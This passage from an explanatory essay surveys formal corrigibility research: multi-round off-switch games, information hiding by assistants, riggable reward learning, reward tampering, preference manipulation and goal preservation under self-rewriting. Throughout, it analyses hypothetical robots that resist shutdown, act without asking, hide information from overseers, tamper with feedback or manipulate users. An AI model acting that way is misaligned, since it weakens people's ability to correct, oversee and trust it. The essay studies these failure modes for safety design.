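H's objections only help if R hears them before it does something irreversible and has no theory that explains them away. A robot convinced that H loves vanilla ice cream but is embarrassed to say so can attribute any number of requests for chocolate to embarrassment.

### More than one round

The one-round game leaves out another reason for a robot to resist shutdown, since a robot that stays on can still be useful later. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and R has two possible actions. Each action is worth either +1 or −1 to H every time R performs it, and R thinks the two values are equally likely. R proposes the first action, and H, who never makes mistakes, tells it to switch off.

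If this were the only round, R would have no reason to disobey. With 99 rounds left, the other action has an even chance of earning 99 in total, so R expects to gain 49.5 by doing nothing now and proposing the other action in the next round.

R interprets "off" as "not that one" because H has no other way to reject an action. Giving her a third answer, "wait", to tell R to drop the proposal but stay on, repairs the game. She would say "wait" whenever the other action was good. If she says "off", R can conclude that neither action is worth performing, so it gains nothing by staying on.

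But the repair depends on H never confusing "off" with "wait". Suppose that 5% of the time she says "off" when she should say "wait". After hearing "off", R still thinks there is about a 5% chance that the other action is good. Over 99 rounds, that chance is worth up to almost 5, while obeying is worth 0. If asking is free, R has a reason to check whether she meant it, and this reason gets stronger as the game gets longer.

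R's disobedience is fairly mild here. R doesn't perform the action H rejected, and it stays idle until it can ask again. This is much less dangerous than Carey's faulty robot, which carries out the plan the human is trying to stop. R's disobedience would still be a serious problem if H wanted R off because leaving it on was harmful in a way R's model didn't include.

Longer tasks also make H's judgement less reliable. If she misjudges 1% of individual steps, and these mistakes are independent, she has a 63% chance of misjudging at least one step in a 100-step plan. R then has more reason to discount her verdict on the whole plan. She could approve only plans in which R asks her before every step, since she can check for this without judging the steps themselves, but she would then have to answer 100 questions.

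With the earlier payoffs of +10 and −20, a robot that is 99% sure a step is good gains only 0.2 by asking, even if H never makes a mistake. If each question lowers her payoff by 1, the robot should go ahead without asking.

In the one-round game, going ahead without asking is the same move as disabling the switch, but in a longer task the two are different. A robot can pick up a cup without permission and still put it down when told to. A builder who tests for acceptance of correction should therefore record separately whether R asks first and whether it stops when told.

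### Reasons not to ask

Neth accepts for the sake of argument that R decides as the theorem describes, and asks how much the theorem has to assume. In his hotel example, booking at once is worth 40 on average, but letting Alice decide is worth 39.68 if she errs 2% of the time. Even after she says no, booking has an expected value of about 2.8, so a robot that could still choose freely would book the hotel anyway.

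Whether R should overrule her depends on whether its prior is reasonable. Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. Designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and he sees no reason to think the right prior will be easier to write down. He also rejects making R believe that people never send misleading signals. A robot that believed this would be bad at many real tasks, including the negotiation game Diplomacy, so people probably wouldn't use it for anything important.

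A robot that knows it is a physical system should also allow for some chance that its own updating will go wrong. In the hotel example, if Alice never errs but R thinks there is a 2% chance that it will act on the opposite of her answer, the arithmetic is the same as before, and R books without asking. Neth claims more generally that any chance of faulty updating, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

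He presents the result as a dilemma between strong assumptions, which let us prove that R defers but may not hold in real systems, and weaker ones, which cover more systems but don't guarantee deference. He concedes that a robot might defer in most cases, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if R's action is irreversible. He also argues that misleading signals are too common for us to assume failures will be rare.

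Benavoli and colleagues respond to several objections of this kind. They answer the point about intractability with their simulations, in which rough approximations were enough for R to defer. Their model also includes human error from the start. They argue that H has no incentive to lie to a robot that is trying to maximise her utility, though they note that a person who knew she was about to make a noisy choice could sometimes do better by misleading R. They describe how R should keep updating over time as an important open problem.

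These replies make it more plausible that a well-designed robot would usually defer. They don't restore the guarantee, which is what Neth was criticising.

### Choices people can't rank

Sometimes H looks unreliable only because R has asked her the wrong kind of question. The off-switch game assumes that she can rank any two options. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions that rank a pair of options in opposite orders.

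Suppose H is choosing between a comfortable hotel, which scores 10 for comfort and 0 for savings, and a cheap one, which scores 0 for comfort and 8 for savings. She may regard them as incomparable. If R forces her to choose, she has to weigh comfort against savings, and her weights may vary from day to day. If her weight on comfort averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.11, she picks the comfortable hotel about 69% of the time.

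When H keeps reversing her choice, a robot R that models her with a single utility function treats the reversals as errors. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of H's utility and believes she makes errors never defers to her. So R could stop deferring to a perfectly rational person because it gave her no way to say "I can't compare these".

The proposed remedy is to let H give that answer and have R learn several utility functions at once. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if H is rational, no other option is then better than deferring on every one of her utility functions. This is weaker than the original theorem, which showed that deferring was at least as good as any other option. When options are incomparable, R may have no best choice, so the builder has to decide what R should do in that case.

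The problem matters beyond assistance games, because developers usually train language models on comparisons that force a rater to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start. That seems too strong for questions where one answer is clearly better, but it is a fair criticism where raters have to trade, say, honesty against kindness.

The same paper explains why a large bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction isn't enough. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, R would rather disobey once it has eleven tasks left to finish. A larger bonus only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus fails too, because every option that includes it has the same infinite value, so R has no reason to prefer a good way of doing a task to a bad one.

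Lexical priority avoids this by having R compare options on obedience first and on the task only if they tie. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of task success can make up for less obedience. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this ranking in rather than learning it. If the training data leave out whether H had asked for a shutdown, R learns to prefer whichever outcome she chose more often, and may then try to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

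Their solution assumes that R always knows whether H has given the instruction and that she never gives it by mistake. The first assumption matters a great deal because if R could never be quite sure that it hadn't missed an instruction, it would put even a tiny reduction in that doubt ahead of all its other work. They describe the same difficulty with a rule against killing, which could forbid R to drive at all because every trip carries some risk of a death. They expect shutdown to be easier to handle because the instruction is clear, provided people have prepared for what happens after the system stops, such as a pilot taking over from an autopilot.

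### How much deference to want

A robot that always obeyed would stop for a confused passenger or a malicious stranger, and one that always asked would be too tiresome to use. If R's uncertainty is well calibrated, it may be better for R to ask only when it has real doubts. This is the main argument against aiming for strict corrigibility, and it makes most of the failures above look less serious, though not Carey's, because his robot is confident and wrong.

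Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, which would let a designer demand obedience in an emergency without demanding it everywhere. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a standard they call shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** R shuts down whenever H tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** R makes sure that H asks for shutdown whenever she would be better off without it, given what she knows.
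- **Caution:** R can always shut down without leaving H worse off than a neutral baseline, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

A robot that meets all three conditions provably has a non-negative expected value for H. It has to keep her able to object, but it doesn't have to ask before every action.

They contrast this with a robot that merely shuts down whenever it should. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she said. It stops at the right times, but she has no control over it, so she couldn't correct it if it were wrong about her wishes.

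*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* points out that neither accepting correction nor being beneficial implies the other. A robot can obey every instruction and still do harm if its user gives bad ones. So a builder has to test for both.

Carey and Everitt reviewed the existing proposals, including CIRL and utility indifference, and found none that gave a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. Their own definition is also demanding for the human. She can always meet the vigilance condition by switching R off every time, but to meet it and still get useful work out of R, she needs to know what R is about to do.

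## Allowing for what the human or the robot cannot see

H can only judge what R is about to do if she can see what matters about it. Often she can't, because R has read code or sensor data that she hasn't. She may also know things about her own computer or workplace that R can't check. A partially observable assistance game allows for both. It adds three items to the CIRL tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

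Ωᴴ and Ωᴿ are the sets of observations that H and R can receive, and O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions. Each player must choose its actions using only its own observations and past actions, except that H still knows θ as well. H and R still share one reward, so their interests don't conflict.

### A robot that doesn't wait for a rational human

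In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues add an off switch to this setting. H and R each receive an observation of a randomly chosen state S. R then acts, switches itself off or waits for H's decision, as in the original game. Both players receive uₐ(S) if the action goes ahead and uₒ(S) if it doesn't. Waiting carries no penalty, H is perfectly rational, and both players know the rules.

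In their main example, H wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. R has some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| H's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
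| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H must decide without knowing which code R has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The pair earns 1 on average.

They do better if R runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. H gives the same answers as before, refusing on 1.0 and agreeing on 2.0. These answers are right for modern code, with which the pair earns 2.5 on average, but would be wrong for legacy code, which works on 1.0 and not on 2.0. Running legacy code without asking earns 1 on average. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

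R still makes the wrong choice in one case in four, when it runs legacy code on version 2.0. H would have stopped it if she had seen the code. If R could tell H which code it has, it could always wait, and they would earn 2. They would also earn 2 if H could tell R her version number, but then R would never need to wait.

Garber and colleagues prove more generally that R can always wait without losing anything if H's observation includes everything that R's reveals about the state, even if neither knows the full state. R never needs to wait if its own observation includes everything that H's reveals. The original off-switch theorem is a case where H knows everything R knows.

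### Better information can mean less waiting

Giving either player better information never lowers the reward from the best pair of policies. But it can make R wait more or less, and its effects aren't always what a builder would expect.

In a variant of the file example, H's version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| H's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
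| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose H can see only the first digit of her version number. R then always waits for her answer, she agrees only on version 2.0, and their average reward is 1. If she can see the full number, she should refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. These answers suit code B, but with code A she would refuse on 1.0, where the code helps, and agree on 1.1, where it does harm. R therefore stops waiting for her answer when it has code A, and the average reward rises to 4/3. If R always waited, the average would be only 7/6.

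Keeping R ignorant doesn't reliably make it wait either. In another example, R fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If R can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it waits only when there are few. After an upgrade that lets it tell them apart, it also waits when there are some.

Communication has similarly uneven effects. In one family of games, R can make three observations. If it can send H no information, it always waits. If it can choose between two messages, it waits only after two of the observations, which can be as rare as we like. With three messages, it can report exactly what it saw, and it can again always wait. The published payoffs produce a tie in the two-message case, because R can earn just as much by always waiting and using one message for two of its observations. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks the tie, so the result holds.

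What H can tell R also affects how often R waits. In another example, R waits 40% of the time if H can send it one bit of information, but only 20% of the time if she can send nothing.

Garber and colleagues find the same effects even when H infers nothing from the fact that R has waited. For such a person, better information can even lower the payoff. In one case, showing her more of the state reduces the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because she becomes more cautious in a situation that R could have handled. R would then have a reason to keep her less informed.

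### Why a helpful robot might hide something

Emmons and colleagues study this kind of behaviour. They define R as interfering with H's observations if it takes an action when another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that adding noise to the more informative observation could produce the less informative one, but not the other way round.

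Often R has no reason to interfere with what H sees. Suppose R tries to install some software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from running it, so she doesn't. If R turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and their average reward is 0.5, so R's best policy is to let her see its failures. RLHF, by contrast, can reward a system for hiding error messages.

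They identify three situations in which R does have a reason to interfere.

**R knows something it can't say.** H asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. R knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but its only available action is to remove entries from the list. If two of the five versions listed are compatible and she picks at random, she has a 40% chance of picking a compatible one. If R removes the other three, any version she picks will be compatible. R no longer has this reason to remove entries if it has no private information, or if it can send her messages freely.

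It also disappears under a different definition, which applies to R's whole policy instead of single actions. If H knows that R removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense.

**R wants to learn what H likes.** H is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a little about the brand of processor, but much more about whether a machine has graphics chips. R can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. Later it has to choose between the two types for her. In the paper's numbers, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type is worth 10 later. If R has no idea what she prefers, the trick lowers her payoff by 0.5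 on average now and raises it by 5 later. R has no reason to do this if she can tell it what she wants, but letting R send messages to her doesn't remove the reason. She could also signal through her choice of computer, but only if the two had agreed on a code beforehand.

**H makes mistakes.** H must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. R can show her the manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting. Suppose she is noisily rational with β = 1. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time. She earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so R should show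 her the summary.

A perfectly rational H would do equally well with either. The result reverses for a very unreliable H, who at β = 0.1 earns about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long page, but the calculation doesn't represent the page's length. The effect comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

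Hiding things can also make H's choice worse, because R may remove information that only H could have used. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each with a value equal to the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. H sees the first number for every product R doesn't hide, and she never chooses a hidden one. R sees the second number for some of the products. When R saw none of the second numbers, every product it hid made the result worse, but hiding became more useful as R saw more of them.

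If R sees two of the second numbers and H always picks the best product she can see, the average is 1.33 when R hides nothing, 1.35 when it hides the least promising product and 1.21 when it hides four. If she picks almost at random, the average when R hides nothing drops to about 1.00, so R should hide four products and in effect choose for her.

### When a warning carries no weight

R may also withhold a warning because it expects H to ignore it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken. Going ahead is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that something is wrong, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot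 continue. She would step in only if she put that chance above 34%.

Asking her lowers the reward by 100. If she reads nothing into the question, she will say yes, so the robot brings down the shelf without asking. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, she would stop it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an operator who minds about the damage. With the shared understanding, asking when the bracket is broken would therefore raise the reward by 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

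Tong shows that with this understanding, it no longer matters how unlikely the operator thought a fault was. Without it, she can still learn over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from the robot's earlier questions, but in both cases at least one bad grab goes ahead first.

The failure depends partly on what the robot is allowed to do. Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the robot can only act or ask. In Garber's version, the robot could also switch itself off, and in this example it would do so unless the other kind of operator stood to gain more than 840 from the grab.

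H can learn something from R's question only if R doesn't ask every time. Designs that make R wait regardless of what it knows lose that information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks waiting above everything else, which removes the odd effects of information on deference. But in the file example, a robot that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75 unless it can also tell H which code it has. The design penalises false messages but counts an empty message as truthful, so R's reason to send an informative one has to come from its task reward, which ranks last.

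### Telling helpful hiding from harmful hiding

An overseer who finds that R has hidden something can start by checking whether any of the good reasons apply. Emmons and colleagues prove that if R and H can exchange messages freely and she makes no mistakes, some optimal pair of policies involves no hiding. A builder can then forbid hiding without worsening the best result the pair can achieve. In practice messages take time and people misunderstand them, so the proof doesn't justify a ban everywhere. It does suggest giving R a way to explain itself and seeing whether the hiding stops. A robot that was removing CUDA versions to be helpful could then show the full list and mark the ones that work. If it goes on removing them, the overseer should look for another explanation.

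It also helps if H knows R's rule for hiding things, because she can then form beliefs that are right on average, although less certain than if she saw everything. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. The CUDA list, for example, could include the line "incompatible versions hidden" and a button to show them. The trick with the two computers is harder to defend. It could work even if H knew that R sometimes does this, because any particular choice might be real. If R labelled the fake choice as hypothetical, it would be asking her a question.

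An assistant's silence alone is weak evidence of bad intent. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) tests whether AI assistants tell their users about messages planted for other AIs, such as a note asking one to cancel a reservation and hide the change. An assistant might refuse the request and report the booking correctly but never mention the note. It might also say nothing because it couldn't decode the message. The study separately measures whether the assistant understood the message, whether it told the user and what it did. A check of selected cases found eleven in which the assistant understood a plain-text message but didn't report it. Leaving out a harmless message isn't necessarily a failure if nobody has told the assistant what to report, so a builder should set a reporting rule before testing for omissions.

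This makes the simpler off-switch theorem harder to apply to a real system. If R knows things that H doesn't, it may act without asking because that is best for her. Garber and colleagues caution that this is only reassuring if the shared payoff captures everything she cares about, and it may not. A robot that always waits for H can also have already made the decision, for example by hiding four of five products so that her final choice has only one option. A test of deference should therefore record what H could see when she agreed, and in some trials give her the missing information to see whether she would have said no.

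## Keeping the robot from changing the objective it serves

A robot that decides what H sees can influence her choices, and over time it may influence what she wants. The basic assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, excludes influence on what she wants. The game draws θ once and R cannot change it, so learning changes R's belief but not its objective.

In real systems, the robot can change the objective it serves in several ways. The procedure that turns a person's answers into an objective may let the robot choose the objective, the robot may corrupt the answers, or it may change the person.

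### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on a reward function while still learning it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother.

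Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. It gives up a point, whichever standard it is judged by, in order to pick its own goal. If it had asked its father, it would have got 10 instead of 9 judged as a banker, and 1 instead of 0 judged as a doctor.

A Bayesian child with a fixed θ wouldn't do this. For this child, one career is right from the start, and a parent's answer is only evidence about which one it is. If the child already knows what each parent will say, it learns nothing from the answers. Its belief stays at even odds whichever parent it asks, so it has no reason to give anything up to ask the mother.

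The same holds if the child can't predict the answer. Suppose the mother leans towards banking and recommends it 90% of the time when it is right for the child and 60% of the time when it isn't. She has a 75% chance of saying "banker", which raises the child's belief in banking from 0.5 to 0.6, and a 25% chance of saying "doctor", which lowers it to 0.2. The average is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as the child's initial belief. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any informant. The child can prefer the parent who knows more, but it can't expect to gain by choosing the one with the more convenient opinion.

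This protection requires R to interpret answers with the same model that it uses to predict them. Suppose R has learned from experience that the mother always says "banker", but its designer wrote a human model in which she is right 90% of the time. R can then predict that asking her will raise its belief in banking to 0.9, which gives it a reason to ask. A designer could easily create this mismatch by training the predictor on data and writing the human model by hand. To check for it, the designer can compare R's present belief with the average belief R expects to hold after each possible question. If the two differ for any question, R can steer its own learning by choosing whether to ask it.

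Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. Here, h is the complete history of actions and observations, μ is the environment, which includes facts such as what each parent would say, and P(r | h) is the probability that the process assigns to reward function r after h.

- The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(r | μ) gives P(r | h) = Σ P(r | μ) · P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments. Facts about the world then determine the reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts.
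- The process is unriggable if, at every point, the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable.

The child's original rule, which is to adopt whatever the first parent says, can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing a parent | The process is |
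|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, and an agent can sometimes exploit this. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White and earns 1 if White wins, or plays as Black and earns 1 if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. If it would win 30% of its games when trying to win, and we ignore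 draws, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.3 to nearly 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour. However, the fixed objective in that counterpart can be strange. In the example of the parents who answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", the child's objective becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. A builder therefore needs to check both whether the objective is fixed and what it is.

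They trained simple agents on a grid-world version of the example, treating the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either and went for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the correct reward. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he stood closer. It expected 5.2 but actually earned 2.45, while an agent that always served the mother's answer earned 5.0.

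### Tampering with feedback

R might also corrupt the answers themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first may affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that quantity, to its reward, though such a path doesn't prove that it has one. If every path from the quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, its only possible reason to influence the quantity is to make it more informative.

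In their example, a user in a grid world wants diamonds, but the program that computes the agent's reward starts with an error and rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the program if the agent passes her, and the agent can also reverse the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's actions through the reward program to its reward.

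One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing a more generous one. If such an agent foresees that a correction from the user would change its later behaviour, it avoids her and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid her, so she corrects it when it passes and it then collects diamonds.

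Everitt and colleagues classify CIRL under a different remedy, direct learning, because feedback in CIRL is only evidence about θ. Feedback affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent has a reason to seek good feedback but no reason to falsify it. In the grid world, the agent goes straight to the user.

The result assumes that H's feedback affects the world only through R. If her ratings also determine whether her employer keeps paying for R, R has a reason to influence them regardless of what she wants. The result also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself and that θ carries no information about how the world will change. Even when these assumptions hold, R may go too far in seeking information, for example by forcefully interrogating H.

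R also relies on a human model that the designer must supply. The noisily rational model describes what a person does, but not messages that R has altered. If R can type "tea" into H's account, and its human model treats every message from that account as H's, R can again predict which way its belief will move.

A third remedy avoids this problem by using the feedback that R would have received if it had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope, but this achieves nothing if we instead tell it to maximise the one that would have been there had we never switched it on. In Everitt and colleagues' version, R follows the feedback it would have received under some fixed, harmless policy.

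R must then be able to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing, and it may ignore legitimate corrections. If R breaks a vase and H tells it to be careful with the china, it might disregard her, because she wouldn't have told it that if R had done nothing.

Protecting the learning process can conflict with letting people repair it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest having R learn by an uninfluenceable process but plan as though that process will never change. R then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process. This leaves open whether R would keep this arrangement if it could rewrite its own code.

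All of these designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. A self-driving car that earns reward when its GPS shows the destination could exploit a bug in the receiver and stay where it is. Computing the reward from the car's beliefs about its location instead of the GPS signal removes this incentive, because a car that knows about the bug doesn't believe it has arrived. This works only if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly.

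### Changing the person

In the direct-learning diagram, no arrow leads from R's actions to θ. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may well affect what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. If we add the arrow, R can affect its reward by changing θ, so it may have a reason to change what H wants.

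Carroll and colleagues model this by making θ part of what changes at each step:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as beliefs and moods. The AI is assumed to know θ and how it changes, so the difficulties that arise don't come from uncertainty about either.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob in either state and that the AI acts three times.

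We could put θ into the state and solve the problem as before, but that doesn't tell us which Bob should judge each action. If the Bob of each moment does, showing him conspiracies earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Who judges each action | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
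| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him | Ignores everything he objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in his first preferences |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at that moment, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Often rules out most useful actions |
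| Myopic reward | Bob at that moment, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob that the designer considers right | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Serving Bob's initial preferences can go wrong if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he loses interest. Asking him again from time to time what he wants doesn't necessarily help, because he will say he wants more.

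This objective can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, while he rates every step at −10.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans isn't a reliable fix. Converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third step onward, so a short planning horizon protects him. But clickbait gains attention immediately and loses trust later, so an AI with a short horizon uses more of it.

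Carroll and colleagues say that training recommender systems on clicks roughly corresponds to optimizing the real-time objective. They say standard RLHF for chatbots roughly corresponds to optimizing the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same influence can look desirable when the same numbers describe a different situation. Suppose Bob hates his first run and then comes to love running. Many people would want an assistant to get him through that first run, even though the rewards are the same as in the conspiracy example.

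ParetoUD, the strictest of the eight, would not allow it, because the Bob who hates running does worse. Kanwal and Tran think this is too conservative, since any system that people use a lot will influence them. They propose letting the AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within limits on how much it shifts her preferences, how much conflict it creates between her short-term wants and her deeper values, and how much she would object to the result at the end. The last limit alone wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up approving of his conversion, so his protection depends mostly on the limit on shifting preferences. Someone also has to set the limits, and the proposal is a sketch without experiments.

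Too much caution also does harm. In the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the population did worse the more strongly its AI held to people's past preferences, although faster updating could offset part of the loss.

The most practical step for a builder is to measure how the assistant influences what people want. She can ask a group of people what they want, give the assistant to a random half of them, ask everyone the same questions again later, and compare the two halves. She should also ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, since afterwards the assistant may have affected their answers. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, and they suggest extending it so that a person can judge a change in her own preferences.

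### If there is no fixed objective

All of this assumes that H has some objective at each moment, even if it changes. *The Specification Trap* questions even this assumption, arguing that some human values are incommensurable. On this view, assuming that H has a utility function is already a judgement about values that her choices can't justify.

The paper also argues that using an AI can change what a value means. Suppose an assistant must get a user's consent before it does anything important. As it becomes part of her daily life and earns her trust, she starts agreeing to things she would once have refused. She still gives explicit approval, but she may not give it freely, a possibility that the people who wrote the rule had no reason to consider. The paper grants that assistance games do better than a fixed reward function because R keeps learning, but they still assume a single utility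 function.

The best reply is to drop that assumption, as Benavoli and colleagues do when they have R learn several utility functions. R then prefers one option to another only if none of them disagrees. Suppose three options score as follows:

| Option | Comfort | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 9 |
| Z | 2 | 1 |

R can reject Z, which is worse than X and Y on both comfort and savings, and leave H to choose between X and Y. R doesn't need to know how much comfort H would give up for more savings. Benavoli and colleagues also expect R to defer more often in this version, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

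*The Specification Trap* objects that this kind of answer only postpones the problem, because someone must eventually pick X or Y and asking a person every time doesn't scale. The objection is strong for a system that moderates millions of posts and must weigh free expression against safety in each one. It is much weaker for an assistant that books one person's hotel, because letting that person choose is an ordinary way to settle the matter. The paper accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

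The reply is weaker against the argument about changing meanings, because R's list of utility functions is still fixed in advance and so leaves out anything H starts to care about later.

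## Checking whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its objective

That list stays fixed only if R can't edit it. So far R has changed its beliefs and behaviour but not its program. AI agents already write code and propose changes to their own components, so a builder has to ask whether R would still serve H after rewriting itself, and whether it would keep the code that lets it learn what she wants.

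### Why an agent might keep its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will protect their goals unless someone designs them not to. An agent has to judge any change to its goal by the goal it has now. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. The agent would now consider that future terrible, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He also doubts that forbidding self-modification would work, since an agent could build a second agent to do whatever it can't do itself.

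He allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to its own stored code, or one that takes up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting unused parts. The third exception is bargaining, which Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström examine in detail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). Suppose Alice's help would give an AI 10 units of utility, and giving her the reward it promises would use up 3. Once she has helped, the AI does better by withholding the reward. She foresees this and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, she helps, and it gains 7 units as measured by its old utility function.

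This requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that those others can see at least part of its utility function. An assistant that negotiates with other people's assistants could easily meet both conditions. Its builder would then need to check its objective after a negotiation as well as before.

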